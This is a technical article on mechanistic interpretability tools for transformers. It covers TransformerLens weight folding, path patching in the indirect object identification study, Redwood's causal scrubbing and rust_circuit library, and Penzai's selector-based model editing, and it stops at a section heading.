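Weights that write to the residual stream can be centered too. If a head adds (5, 1), the next normalization subtracts the mean of the whole vector, so the effect is the same as if the head had added (2, −2). Nanda wrote that he wasn't convinced this was useful, since it only removes one direction out of 768, but it helps when a researcher compares weights directly. The dot product of what the head writes with what the neuron reads gives an estimate of how strongly this head drives the neuron. The uncentered vectors (5, 1) and (6, 2) give 32, but the centered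 ones give 8, which is the only part that can affect the model, apart from the division by the standard deviation.

The library also centers the unembedding matrix, for a different reason. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities that the softmax produces. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, centering makes it harder to be misled by components that raise every logit equally.

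Folding the final normalization produces a bias for each token, although GPT-2's original unembedding has none. Common tokens get large values, such as 6.98 for "the", and very rare ones get about −3.8. "John" gets 2.90 and "Mary" 1.60, which makes "John" 3.7 times as likely as "Mary" if everything else is equal. A researcher who tests a single prompt can therefore mistake this general bias toward "John" for something the model inferred from the sentence. Swapping the names and averaging the results removes the bias.

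Models such as LLaMA use RMS normalization, which doesn't subtract the mean, so the mean of the residual stream can affect later layers. For these models, the library folds in the scale but must not center the weights.

Folding leaves the division by the standard deviation in place. The library puts a hook point, `hook_scale`, on the divisor so researchers can read it or hold it fixed. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Khara and colleagues, 2025) removes layer normalization entirely from GPT-2 models up to GPT-2 XL, the largest. This requires additional training and produces a slightly different model, while folding only rewrites the existing one.

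### Whether the copy equals the original

In exact arithmetic, the rewritten model assigns the same probability to every next token as the original. The centered unembedding shifts the logits by a constant, so comparing them directly can show a mismatch even when nothing is wrong, and comparing log probabilities avoids this. Both models also need the same input tokens. `to_tokens` puts a beginning-of-text marker in front of the prompt by default, which shifts every position by one and changes the predictions.

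The rewritten model's internal activations may not match the original's, and this can change the result of an experiment. A head's values include a constant bias. Because the attention weights add up to 1, this bias adds the same amount to the head's output whatever the head attends to. The library moves this constant into the layer's output bias. Setting the head's z to zero then removes the constant in the original model but not in the rewritten one, so the two ablations can give different logits. Replacing z with its average, or with its value from another prompt, gives the same result in both models, which is one more reason to avoid ablating with zeros.

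Computers also round their results, so the order of operations matters. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and multiplies a normalized activation of 1.19 by a scale of 1.13 and a weight of 1.27. The original model multiplies the activation by the scale first, which rounds to 1.34, and then by the weight, which gives 1.70. The folded model first combines the scale and weight into 1.44, and then multiplies by the activation to get 1.71. Real models keep more digits, but they also perform billions of operations.

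In most models, these errors stay small because a slightly different input produces a slightly different output. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception. At each layer, Mixtral scores eight experts for every token and runs only the top two. If the second and third experts score 1.501 and 1.500, a rounding error can swap them and send the token through a different expert's weights. TransformerLens' developers found that the errors in Mixtral's logits had a standard deviation of 0.002. An error of that size changes the relative probability of two tokens by only 0.2%, which is harmless for most experiments. But the standard deviation doesn't show how large the errors become for tokens that switch experts, which are the ones that matter in a study of routing.

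The developers suggest two remedies: loading the model with `from_pretrained_no_processing`, which doesn't rewrite its weights, and using a more precise number format. The first removes the errors that come from folding, but some rounding differences can remain because the model still runs on the library's own code rather than Hugging Face's.

### The indirect object identification study

Wang and his colleagues used their copy of the library to explain how GPT-2 small completes a certain kind of sentence about two people. In one example, Mary and John go to the store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification, or IOI. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than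 the other name's, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same model and task, probably because it uses a stricter criterion that requires the correct name to have the highest logit in the whole vocabulary.

Ordinary activation patching shows how much a head affects the answer in total, but not how. If one head changes where a second head attends, and the second head writes the answer, patching either one lowers the logit of "Mary". Wang and colleagues developed path patching to distinguish the two heads' roles. It replaces a head's output only along the route to a chosen receiver, such as the query of another head.

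The method needs a second prompt in which three unrelated names take the places of Mary, John and John. This version measures the route from one head to another head's query at the final token:

```python
def path_patch(model, orig, new, sender, receiver):
    (s_layer, s_head), (r_layer, r_head) = sender, receiver
    query = f"blocks.{r_layer}.attn.hook_q"
    saved = {}

    _, new_cache = model.run_with_cache(new)            # run A
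    _, orig_cache = model.run_with_cache(orig)          # run B

    def freeze(z, hook):
        z = orig_cache[hook.name].clone()
        if hook.layer() == s_layer:
            z[:, :, s_head] = new_cache[hook.name][:, :, s_head]
        return z

    def save_query(q, hook):
        saved["q"] = q[:, -1, r_head].clone()

    def patch_query(q, hook):
        q[:, -1, r_head] = saved["q"]
        return q

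    model.run_with_hooks(orig, fwd_hooks=[              # run C
        (lambda name: name.endswith("hook_z"), freeze),
        (query, save_query)])
    return model.run_with_hooks(                        # run D
        orig, fwd_hooks=[(query, patch_query)])
```

Run A records the activations on the new prompt, and run B records them on the original prompt. Run C uses the original prompt but gives the sending head its output from the new prompt. All other heads keep their original outputs, so the change can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP layers, which the model recomputes. The function saves the resulting query.

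Run D uses the original prompt again and replaces only this query. Everything after it runs normally, so the drop in the logit difference measures how much the route matters. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

To find heads that affect the logits directly, they used the final state of the residual stream as the receiver. With this receiver, run C already produces the patched logits, so run D is unnecessary. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small then takes 146 forward passes per batch of prompts, two to record the activations and one for each head.

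Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backward. Only a few heads had a large direct effect on the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 made the logit difference much smaller, so these heads support the correct answer. They attend mostly to "Mary", and further tests showed that they copy whatever name they attend to. The researchers called these heads name movers.

The next question was why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Path patching into their queries pointed to four heads in layers 7 and 8. These attend from the final token to the second "John" and make the name movers avoid the first one. They are in the same layers where Nanda's patching demo shows information moving to the final token. Tracing the values of these four heads back led to heads that detect the repeated name. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

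| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
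| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Become important when the name movers are missing |

The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the website of ICLR, the conference that accepted the paper, gives 28 heads instead of 26. GPT-5's description of the circuit, printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), wrongly credits the study to Anthropic and lists head 5.8 instead of 5.5 as a main induction head.

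The induction heads here mainly pass on the position of the first "John", rather than copying a token to the output as they usually do. To separate this position signal from information about the name itself, Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads with outputs from six altered sets of prompts. Reversing the position signal changed the logit difference by about 4.6, compared with about 2 for the name signal.

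Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that ablating all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, the backup name movers, took over. They suspected that dropout during training had made the model robust to missing parts, but did not test this. Such compensation is a general problem for ablation experiments, because a small effect doesn't prove that a component was unimportant in the normal run.

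### How much the circuit explains

To test the circuit on its own, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average over prompts containing three unrelated names, calculated separately for each template. The original IOI prompts all contain a repeated name, so averaging over them would have preserved information that helps solve the task.

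The circuit alone reached a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. Wang and colleagues call this measure faithfulness. The figure applies only to attention heads, because all the MLP layers stayed intact. Ablating any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but ablating all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task.

Faithfulness also turned out to be a weak test. A 13-head circuit with no backup or negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit. If a model has two parallel mechanisms for the same task, a circuit that contains only one of them can still be perfectly faithful.

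Wang and colleagues therefore also tested for completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still performed alike. When they removed random heads or whole classes of heads, the larger circuit stayed close to the model, while the simpler one did much worse. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations of heads, they found gaps of up to 3.09 between the larger circuit and the model, almost as large as the original logit difference, so the circuit's 26 heads don't capture everything the model does. The simpler circuit had similarly large gaps in this search.

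The explanation still predicted a failure. If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, repeating the correct name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" to the prompts, and the model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the other name instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

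The study showed that a small team could use hooks to trace a circuit through a real language model, but also that hooks become awkward when researchers need to test many kinds of route. The `path_patch` function only handles routes from a head to another head's query. A route into a key or value, or through three heads in a row, needs different hook functions, and the researcher must check that these functions freeze the right activations. Testing an explanation of the whole circuit means specifying many such routes at once. Redwood developed causal scrubbing for these tests, and its Rust library represents the network as an expression in which researchers can separate and rewrite individual routes.

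## Redwood's Rust circuit library: the network as an algebraic expression

Redwood's researchers wanted to test claims about the connections between components, but ordinary model code does not represent each connection separately. For example, a researcher might claim that a head in layer 1 gets its values only from the token embeddings, not from the heads in layer 0. But by the time the head reads the residual stream, the model has already added the embeddings and the layer-0 outputs into one vector.

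Suppose the embedding contributes 3 to one entry of this vector and layer 0 contributes 4. The head computes both its query and its value from the sum, 7. To test the claim, a researcher replaces layer 0's contribution with its output on an unrelated text, say 1, but only for the value. The head should still compute its query from 7, but its value from 3 + 1 = 4. The model's code stores this sum in a single variable, which can't hold both numbers.

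A researcher using hooks can get around this by running the model several times and saving arrays between runs, as the path patching function for EasyTransformer does. Redwood instead treated the network as an algebraic expression, in which a researcher can write the sum out twice and change only one copy.

### What the library does

Redwood wrote the library in Rust, a fast compiled language, and researchers used it from Python. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists it as rust_circuit, with builds of version 0.4.5 for Linux. The compressed source code grew from 124 kB in version 0.2.64 to 604 kB in version 0.4.5. Neither version's page has a description. Redwood Research calls it a "powerful library for manipulating neural nets (and computational graphs more generally)" in the announcement of a research program, and mentions using it to run intervention experiments and get activations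 out of models.

The public descriptions of the library leave out the details that would matter most to a user, such as its node types and how it finds parts of a network, simplifies an expression or chooses an efficient way to evaluate it. Redwood's published experiments do show which operations the researchers needed, because each experiment consists of rewriting a network's graph and giving different inputs to its parts.

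An expression is a tree. In `a × (b + c)`, the multiplication is at the root, and its two branches are `a` and the sum of `b` and `c`. For a neural network, the leaves are arrays such as embeddings and weights, and the other nodes are operations on them. Without layer normalization, a two-layer attention-only model looks like this in ordinary notation:

```
r      = emb + a0(emb)
logits = U · (r + a1(r))
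       = U · (emb + a0(emb) + a1(emb + a0(emb)))
```

Here `a0` and `a1` are the attention layers and `U` is the unembedding matrix. In the last line, `a0(emb)` appears once in the direct path to the output and once as an input to layer 1, so a researcher can change either occurrence without affecting the other.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* allows any rewrite that leaves the output unchanged for every input. Besides duplicating a component, researchers can split an activation into the part in some subspace and the remainder, to test whether only the subspace carries the information of interest. They can also test a formula that predicts an activation. If the formula predicts 4.8 and the activation is 5.0, they write the activation as 4.8 + 0.2 and replace the 0.2 with the formula's error on another input. If that error is −0.3, the model gets 4.5 instead of 5.0. If the formula is good,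 the errors are small and swapping them should do little harm.

### How the number of terms grows

A researcher can also multiply out the whole expression. Take a two-layer attention-only model with 12 heads per layer, and hold the attention patterns and the normalization divisors fixed at their values from one run. Each head is then a linear function of the residual stream. If A is the sum of the 12 heads in layer 0, B the sum of those in layer 1, and x the embeddings, the final residual stream is

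```
(1 + B)(1 + A) x  =  x + Ax + Bx + BAx
```

The term x is the direct path from the embeddings to the output. Ax and Bx each contain 12 paths through one head, and BAx contains 12 × 12 = 144 paths through two heads. These (1 + 12)² = 169 terms sum exactly to the model's final residual stream.

With four layers the number rises to 13⁴ = 28,561:

| Heads on the path | Paths in two layers | Paths in four layers |
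|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 24 | 48 |
| 2 | 144 | 864 |
| 3 | – | 6,912 |
| 4 | – | 20,736 |
| All | 169 | 28,561 |

A model with GPT-2 small's 12 layers would have about 23 trillion such paths, even without its MLP layers.

Computing the paths one by one is rarely necessary. To get the combined contribution of the 13 paths that pass through head 0.3, a researcher can replace A with this head and compute (1 + B) times its output in a single pass. The order of multiplication also affects the amount of computation. In GPT-2 small, a head's value matrix is 768 × 64 and its output matrix is 64 × 768. Applying one after the other takes about 98,000 multiplications per token. Combining them first gives a 768 × 768 matrix, which takes about 590,000 multiplications per token to apply. The result is the same, so software for this kind of research has to find an efficient form of an expression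 as well as a correct one.

Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out why heads attend where they do. A head in layer 1 computes its queries from a sum of 13 terms (the embeddings and 12 head outputs) and its keys from another such sum, so each attention score contains 169 products. If the head multiplied its values directly by these scores, this head alone would have 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 combinations. But a real transformer applies a softmax to the scores first, and the softmax of a sum isn't the sum of the softmaxes, so this expansion isn't exact.

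### Causal scrubbing

Redwood's main method for testing explanations was causal scrubbing, described in its 2022 series of posts, *Causal Scrubbing*. An explanation implies which activations researchers can replace without changing the model's behavior. To test the explanation, they make those replacements and measure whether the behavior changes.

A hypothesis consists of the model's computational graph, a simpler graph that represents the explanation, and a mapping between the two. Suppose a model receives two whole numbers and predicts whether their sum is even or odd. According to the explanation, component P records whether the first number is even, component Q does the same for the second, and the output layer compares them. The model also has a component R, which supposedly doesn't matter. For the input (4, 7), the test works as follows:

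1. Start at the output and keep the correct answer for (4, 7), which is "odd".
2. Choose a random input whose first number is even, such as (10, 3), and compute P on it.
3. Choose a random input whose second number is odd, such as (6, 9), and compute Q on it.
4. Choose any input at all, such as (5, 2), and compute R on it.
5. Pass these three activations to the output layer and compute the loss (a measure of prediction error) for the answer "odd".
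6. Repeat this for many inputs and compare the average loss with the original model's.

If P also records the size of the first number, and the output layer uses it, the mismatched activations will raise the loss. If P reads from earlier components, the method also works backward from (10, 3) and gives each of them an input that matches (10, 3) on the feature the explanation assigns to that component.

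Redwood's researchers prove in the appendix that this procedure gives the most random (highest-entropy) distribution in which the inputs to each step have the statistics the explanation predicts. The test therefore won't leave a part unchanged when the explanation wrongly treats it as irrelevant.

Researchers using the method must also settle questions that an informal explanation leaves open. For example, they must choose whether the activations of two components that supposedly don't matter come from the same random text or from two different ones. Using different texts is a stricter test because it also breaks any relationship between the two components' activations.

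A graph makes these tests easier to set up because P and R may both read from layer 0, but P needs layer 0's output for (10, 3) and R needs it for (5, 2). The method therefore copies shared components until each copy feeds only one component, which turns the graph into a tree. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) calls the result a "treeified" model and notes that causal scrubbing resamples activations both inside and outside the proposed circuit.

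The number of copies grows quickly with depth. In an attention-only model, each layer's queries, keys and values read the residual stream, which also continues past the layer, so each layer needs four copies of its input. A two-layer model therefore needs four copies of layer 0, a three-layer model needs 16, and a 12-layer model needs 4¹¹, or about 4 million. Researchers can let copies share an input where the explanation doesn't distinguish them. Redwood's later paper *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) uses a simpler method that tests which paths matter without requiring an explanation of every component.

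### Why Redwood resampled activations

Redwood preferred to replace activations with ones from other inputs, rather than with zeros or averages. The appendix gives an example of a model with three modules, trained with dropout. The model normally uses M1 and M2, but if dropout removes M2, it uses M3 in its place. Replacing M2 with its average, which is zero in this example, has the same effect as dropout, so the model uses M3 and M2 seems unimportant. If M2's activation comes from another input, it still looks normal, so the model doesn't switch to M3, and the wrong information from M2 makes the prediction worse.

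The researchers call this example somewhat unrealistic, but something similar happened in the indirect object identification study, where backup heads took over after Wang and his colleagues ablated the name mover heads.

The case for averages is mainly practical. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) draws heavily on causal scrubbing, but its circuits don't fully meet that standard, and early tests showed that even part of it was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. The paper defends averages on the grounds that unusual activations should harm a model's performance much more often than they help it, in which case mean ablation would usually make a circuit look worse than it is. This is plausible for most components, but M2 and M3 show how an average can hide a component's importance. The paper also ablates the parts identified as relevant to check that performance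 collapses without them.

### The induction-head experiment

Redwood's clearest example of the method concerns induction heads, which continue "Mrs. Durs" with "ley" if "Mr. Dursley" appeared earlier. The usual explanation, which StefanHex gave for "Alex Hart", is that a head in layer 0 copies information about "urs" to the position of "ley", and an induction head in layer 1 later uses that information to find and copy "ley".

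*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this explanation on an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads. From their attention patterns, the researchers identified heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and 0.0 as the head that attends to the previous token. They tested the model on web text, at tokens where induction tends to help. The original model's loss was 0.160. When the two induction heads received unrelated texts instead, the loss rose to 0.213. The researchers scored each explanation by how much of this 0.053 increase it avoided:

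```
share recovered = (0.213 − scrubbed loss) / (0.213 − 0.160)
```

The score can be negative or above 100%, so it isn't strictly a share.

The explanation makes a separate claim about each input to the induction heads. The values should depend only on the embeddings. With `emb2` for the embeddings of an unrelated text, the test of this claim changes one term:

```
original:  Q, K from emb + a0(emb)     V from emb + a0(emb)
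scrubbed:  Q, K from emb + a0(emb)     V from emb + a0(emb2)
```

This recovered 90% of the loss. The queries should also depend only on the embeddings, but testing this recovered just 51%. The keys should depend only on what head 0.0 copies from the previous token, and testing this recovered 79%. Making all three changes at once recovered only 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

They then revised the explanation four times:

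| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. All layer-0 heads contribute, but their attention patterns can come from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Four layer-0 heads run normally for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
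| 4. As in 2, but for queries, three heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The first revision helped because most layer-0 heads attend partly to the current token regardless of the text. This changes the token's representation in a predictable way, which the induction heads can use. The second revision lets the induction heads match several tokens, so " D" and "urs" together are better evidence than "urs" alone.

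The third revision has the highest score but explains less. Heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 often attend to earlier copies of the current token. These copies can be anywhere in the text, so an attention pattern from another text misses them. Running these heads and head 0.0 normally avoids the problem, but then the test gives no evidence about what they do.

The fourth revision is more specific. In layer 0, every copy of a token has the same embedding, so attending to an earlier copy gives the same output as attending to the current token. The researchers used the a = b + (a − b) rewrite to split the output of the three heads into what it would be if they attended only to the current token, plus an error term, which they took from the other text. The complete explanation recovered 86%. The post's introduction gives 89% for the refined explanation, which doesn't match any of the detailed results.

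When Redwood asked some of the people who had proposed the usual explanation of induction heads to guess its score, their answers were roughly right. They apparently already thought of it as a simplification, so the 35% score doesn't mean that earlier researchers had been badly mistaken. The experiment measured how much the explanation left out, and showed that most of what was missing concerned where the heads attend, not what they copy.

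### The parenthesis classifier

Redwood also applied the method to a tiny transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced, as in "(())". The researchers had already worked out by hand what the parts of the model did. Their high-level claims recovered 88% to 93% of the loss, but a more detailed version recovered only 72%.

The 72% is less impressive than it sounds. It corresponds to a loss of 1.22, while predicting a 26% chance of balance for every string, the true share in the data, gives a loss of only 0.573. The percentage is so high because the researchers' baseline randomly matched the model's predictions with correct answers from other strings, which gives a very confident model a very high loss. If the original model's loss was close to zero, the baseline loss must have been about 4.4, and reducing 4.4 to 1.22 counts as recovering 72%.

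One of the researchers later acknowledged that the post should have made this comparison. He still considered the explanation meaningful, because the scrubbed model keeps the original's extreme confidence and is penalized heavily for each mistake. He expected its predictions, once rescaled, to do much better than the constant guess. He may be right, but he gave no result for this, so the 72% alone is weak evidence for the detailed explanation.

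### What a high score can't establish

Redwood's researchers said that causal scrubbing can reject an explanation but not confirm one. One reason is that any rewrite of the model with the same output is valid. For example, a table listing the model's output for every input would pass the test perfectly without explaining how the model works.

The problem also affects individual steps. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses an example in which part of a model computes 1/x for a positive input x but is explained as storing x. Causal scrubbing replaces the activation with one from another input that has the same x, and therefore the same 1/x, so nothing changes and the wrong explanation gets a perfect score. The paper proposes additional criteria that can distinguish x from 1/x if the translation between the explanation and the model's activations has to be simple, for example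 linear.

### REMIX

In the winter of 2022–23, Redwood Research ran REMIX, a month-long program in which many people used causal scrubbing to study transformers in parallel. It hoped to get many more explanations of model behaviors like the ones its staff had produced. It also wanted to find people to hire and to practice running a large collaborative project, in case alignment research needed one later.

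Redwood argued for doing this on a large scale because causal scrubbing gave everyone the same standard of evidence, without which it had expected research by a large group to be unreliable. Even a test that could only reject explanations would make the participants' work much faster to review. Redwood also said that it had already used its methodology to learn a fair amount about how transformers produce several behaviors, and that its library made it quick to specify complicated experiments that would be "quite error-prone and painful with other tools". The claim about the library is plausible for experiments like the fourth revision above, but Redwood was recruiting for the program and gave no comparison with other tools.

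Critics outside Redwood thought the program had grown too quickly. In the spring of 2023 they wrote that Redwood had temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior people, and that many projects lacked mentoring and failed in ways Redwood could have foreseen. They also questioned whether the program was justified when Redwood didn't plan to pursue this line of research for more than another six months. The claims about mentoring came from private conversations, and the critics didn't identify the projects, so outsiders can't check those claims.

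Two Redwood researchers, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, have since confirmed the change of direction in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, published on 4 January 2026. The REMIX announcement had called mechanistic interpretability "one of the most promising research directions for helping prevent AI takeover", but Greenblatt recalls that they were already much more pessimistic before the program began. Shlegeris remembers wondering whether the field deserved so much of their effort during a week-long break around December 2022.

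### "Is" versus "was"

Part of this pessimism came from a project that Redwood left mostly unpublished. Greenblatt wanted to know how small language models, with two to four layers, predict whether "is" or "was" is more likely to come next. He chose this task because mistakes on it make up a relatively large part of a model's errors, not because he expected a neat answer.

The method rewrote the model as a sum of terms. First-order terms show how each word on its own affects the prediction, second-order terms show the additional effect of pairs of words, and so on. A term's order is the number of words that act together, not the number of heads on a path.

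Greenblatt read a lot of web text and found a large collection of small rules. Individual words pushed the prediction one way or the other, second-order terms subtracted part of that effect, and some heads attended more to capitalized words. He found no short way to write down all these rules, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model. He got further with custom "polynomial" language models, which made some of the decompositions easier.

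The higher-order terms also took a great deal of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table of first-order effects has 50,000 entries. A table for ordered pairs has 2.5 billion, and one for groups of five has about 3 × 10²³. No computer can store the last table, so researchers have to keep such terms as unevaluated expressions and compute only the parts or totals they need. Greenblatt says that making the computation of fifth-order terms efficient enough was tricky, and that Redwood wrote a lot of code for it.

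### How Shlegeris and Greenblatt judge the work

Shlegeris now thinks that "what we should have done is not do interpretability, basically". He would rather have spent the time thinking about how AI was likely to develop and what a safety plan should look like. Greenblatt doesn't have a strong view on what they should have done instead, but finds skipping interpretability "pretty reasonable". Shlegeris still considers some interpretability research worthwhile, though for different reasons from Redwood's original ones.

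Causal scrubbing contributed to this change of mind. Redwood used it to score several explanations researchers had proposed over the years, and Shlegeris recalls that the results were "pretty unimpressive". Greenblatt draws the more general lesson from the "is" and "was" project that when an intervention shows that a mechanism contributes to a behavior, researchers can easily treat it as the whole explanation. A long tail of other mechanisms may together matter more.

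More fundamentally, they doubt that a shorter description of a network exists at all. Proteins are a useful unit in biology because their parts interact with each other far more than with anything else. Shlegeris and Greenblatt suspect that transformers have no comparable unit above the level of their basic mathematical operations, so any simpler description would lose a lot. If they are right, a library can still rewrite a network exactly, but no exact version will be short enough for a person to understand. Greenblatt notes that his evidence comes from small models, although he doubts that larger ones are much easier to explain.

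These doubts concern mechanistic interpretability and would apply equally to research with hooks. The two make narrower comments about software. Greenblatt regrets how much effort went into infrastructure, especially for work on cumulants, statistics that extend variance and covariance to larger groups of variables. He spent too long getting the infrastructure to work and then couldn't take the research very far. He considers research based on higher-order terms somewhat promising, but probably the wrong strategy because it is "not native to the way that models work".

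Neither of them gives a verdict on rust_circuit as a tool for intervention experiments. They regret putting so much work into building machinery before they knew whether the research would be worthwhile. They drew a similar conclusion from a later project on detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers. They first tried complicated methods based partly on causal scrubbing, but simple baselines did better, and they regret not finding this out sooner.

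Many interpretability experiments only require replacing or rearranging a model's components, not expanding the model into individual terms. Penzai was built around this simpler kind of editing.

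## Penzai: changing a model by editing its data structure

Penzai is built on JAX, where hooks work badly. Its users instead insert, replace or remove pieces of a model and then run the edited copy. These pieces, such as one matrix multiplication or one softmax, are larger than the smallest ones in Redwood's library, which could break a network down into the individual terms of a sum.

### JAX and pure functions

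JAX is Google's library for fast numerical computing in Python. *Building production AI on Google Cloud TPUs with JAX* (Iyer and Kilaru, 2025) names Anthropic, xAI and Apple among the companies that use JAX to build large models. Its main feature is a set of functions that turn one function into another. `jax.jit(f)` is a compiled version of `f`, `jax.grad(f)` computes its derivatives, and `jax.vmap(f)` applies it to a whole batch at once.

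These transformations expect pure functions. A pure function's result depends only on its arguments, and the function changes nothing outside itself. When a program first calls `jax.jit(f)`, JAX runs the Python code of `f` with placeholders that have a shape but no values. It records the operations, compiles them, and uses the compiled program for all later calls with inputs of the same shape. Suppose `f` is not pure because it runs a transformer with a hook that appends each attention pattern to a global list. After 100 calls, the list contains the placeholders from the first call and no numbers, because the Python code ran only once. A hook added after the first call never runs.

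DeepMind (2020) described how JAX's transformations complicate the use of objects with changing state. Johnson says this is why hook-based analysis has been especially awkward in JAX.

JAX accepts structured arguments called pytrees, which are nested containers, such as lists and dictionaries, with arrays as their leaves. If a layer's weights are `{"W": W, "b": b}`, differentiating with `jax.grad` gives a dictionary with the same two keys and the derivatives as values. A whole model can also be a pytree, an approach Penzai took from an earlier JAX library called Equinox. If a researcher edits such a model and passes it to a compiled function, the edit is part of the argument, and JAX recompiles the function if the edit changed the model's structure.

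### A model object that mirrors the forward pass

Printing a PyTorch model lists its modules, but the modules' Python methods determine what happens to the data. In LLaMA's eager code, for example, the softmax is one line in one of these methods, so it doesn't appear in the list. Johnson's central idea is to put every step of the forward pass into the model object. Changing the object then changes the computation, and printing it shows what will run.

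In simplified form, one block (an attention layer and an MLP layer) of Google's Gemma model looks like this in Penzai:

```
TransformerBlock
  Residual
    RMSLayerNorm
    Attention
      input_to_query:        Linear, ApplyRoPE
      input_to_key:          Linear, ApplyRoPE
      input_to_value:        Linear
      query_key_to_attn:     dot product, causal mask, Softmax
      attn_value_to_output:  weighted sum, Linear
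  Residual
    RMSLayerNorm
    TransformerFeedForward
```

Primitive layers such as `Linear` and `ApplyRoPE` do the arithmetic. `Linear` multiplies by a weight matrix, and `ApplyRoPE` rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Combinators such as `Residual` and `Attention` only run their child layers in a fixed arrangement. `Residual` adds its children's output to its own input. `Sequential` runs its children one after another, and `BranchAndMultiplyTogether` runs them in parallel and multiplies the results, which Gemma's MLP layers need.

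`Attention` has no weights and computes no dot products. All it does is pass data between its five children:

```python
def __call__(self, x, **side):
    q = self.input_to_query(x, **side)
    k = self.input_to_key(x, **side)
    v = self.input_to_value(x, **side)
    pattern = self.query_key_to_attn((q, k), **side)
    return self.attn_value_to_output((pattern, v), **side)
```

The same combinator therefore works for models with different kinds of attention. Only the children change.

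TransformerLens handles such differences with settings and `if` statements in one large class. Penzai's conventions avoid both wherever possible. A builder function reads the configuration once and assembles the right layers, so the finished model doesn't contain the settings. Penzai (2024) also says that different modes of operation should be different classes. In many libraries, a dropout layer checks on every run whether the model is in training. A Penzai user instead deletes the dropout layers after training.

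Each layer takes one main input, usually the previous layer's output. Anything else it needs, such as token positions or an attention mask, arrives as a "side input", a keyword argument that combinators pass on to all their children. Layers ignore the side inputs they don't use, so a researcher can insert a new layer almost anywhere without changing the code around it. A custom layer must accept side inputs even if it never uses them. An example in Penzai's *Changes in the V2 API* doesn't accept them and would crash inside a transformer.

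A model's data structure matches its computation only down to the level of primitive layers. Each primitive layer runs ordinary Python code, and a researcher has to read that code to know what a custom layer does.

### Two edits with selectors

Penzai's tool for editing models is the selector, `pz.select`. It picks out parts of a model by type or by position and returns an edited copy. This code inserts a layer after the softmax in every attention layer:

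```python
attentions = pz.select(model).at_instances_of(pz.nn.Attention)
softmaxes = attentions.at_instances_of(pz.nn.Softmax)
edited = softmaxes.insert_after(new_layer)
```

The new layer receives the attention pattern as input, and its output is then multiplied by the values. It can therefore do what a hook on TransformerLens' `hook_pattern` does, but Penzai's programmers didn't have to provide a hook point there. The original model stays unchanged, and the edited copy takes up almost no extra memory because the two share all unedited parts.

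The following layer saves the pattern:

```python
@pz.pytree_dataclass
class Save(pz.nn.Layer):
    slot: pz.StateVariable

    def __call__(self, x, **side):
        self.slot.value = x
        return x
```

In a 28-layer model, combining it with the code above keeps only the last layer's attention pattern, because `insert_after` puts the same slot into every attention layer and each layer overwrites the previous one's pattern. Penzai's tutorial *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024) avoids this with `apply_and_inline`, which calls a function for each selected softmax and so can create a new slot each time. The tutorial also uses `assert_count_is(28)` to check that a selection has the expected number of parts, a sensible precaution when selecting by type.

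The second edit replaces layers instead of inserting them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices A and B, so that the layer computes

```
W x + B (A x)
```

If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8, A is 8 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 8, which makes 65,536 trainable entries in total, or 0.4% as many. In Penzai, the replacement is again one selection:

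```python
linears = pz.select(model).at_instances_of(pz.nn.Linear)
adapted = linears.apply(add_adapter)
```

`add_adapter` takes a `Linear` layer and returns a layer that contains the old weights and the two new matrices. Penzai's *Guide* describes a ready-made version in the toolshed, the library's collection of utilities. The user first freezes the existing weights so that training can't change them. The user can also add adapters to only part of the model by selecting fewer layers, such as only the `Linear` layers that compute queries.

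### Ablating one head

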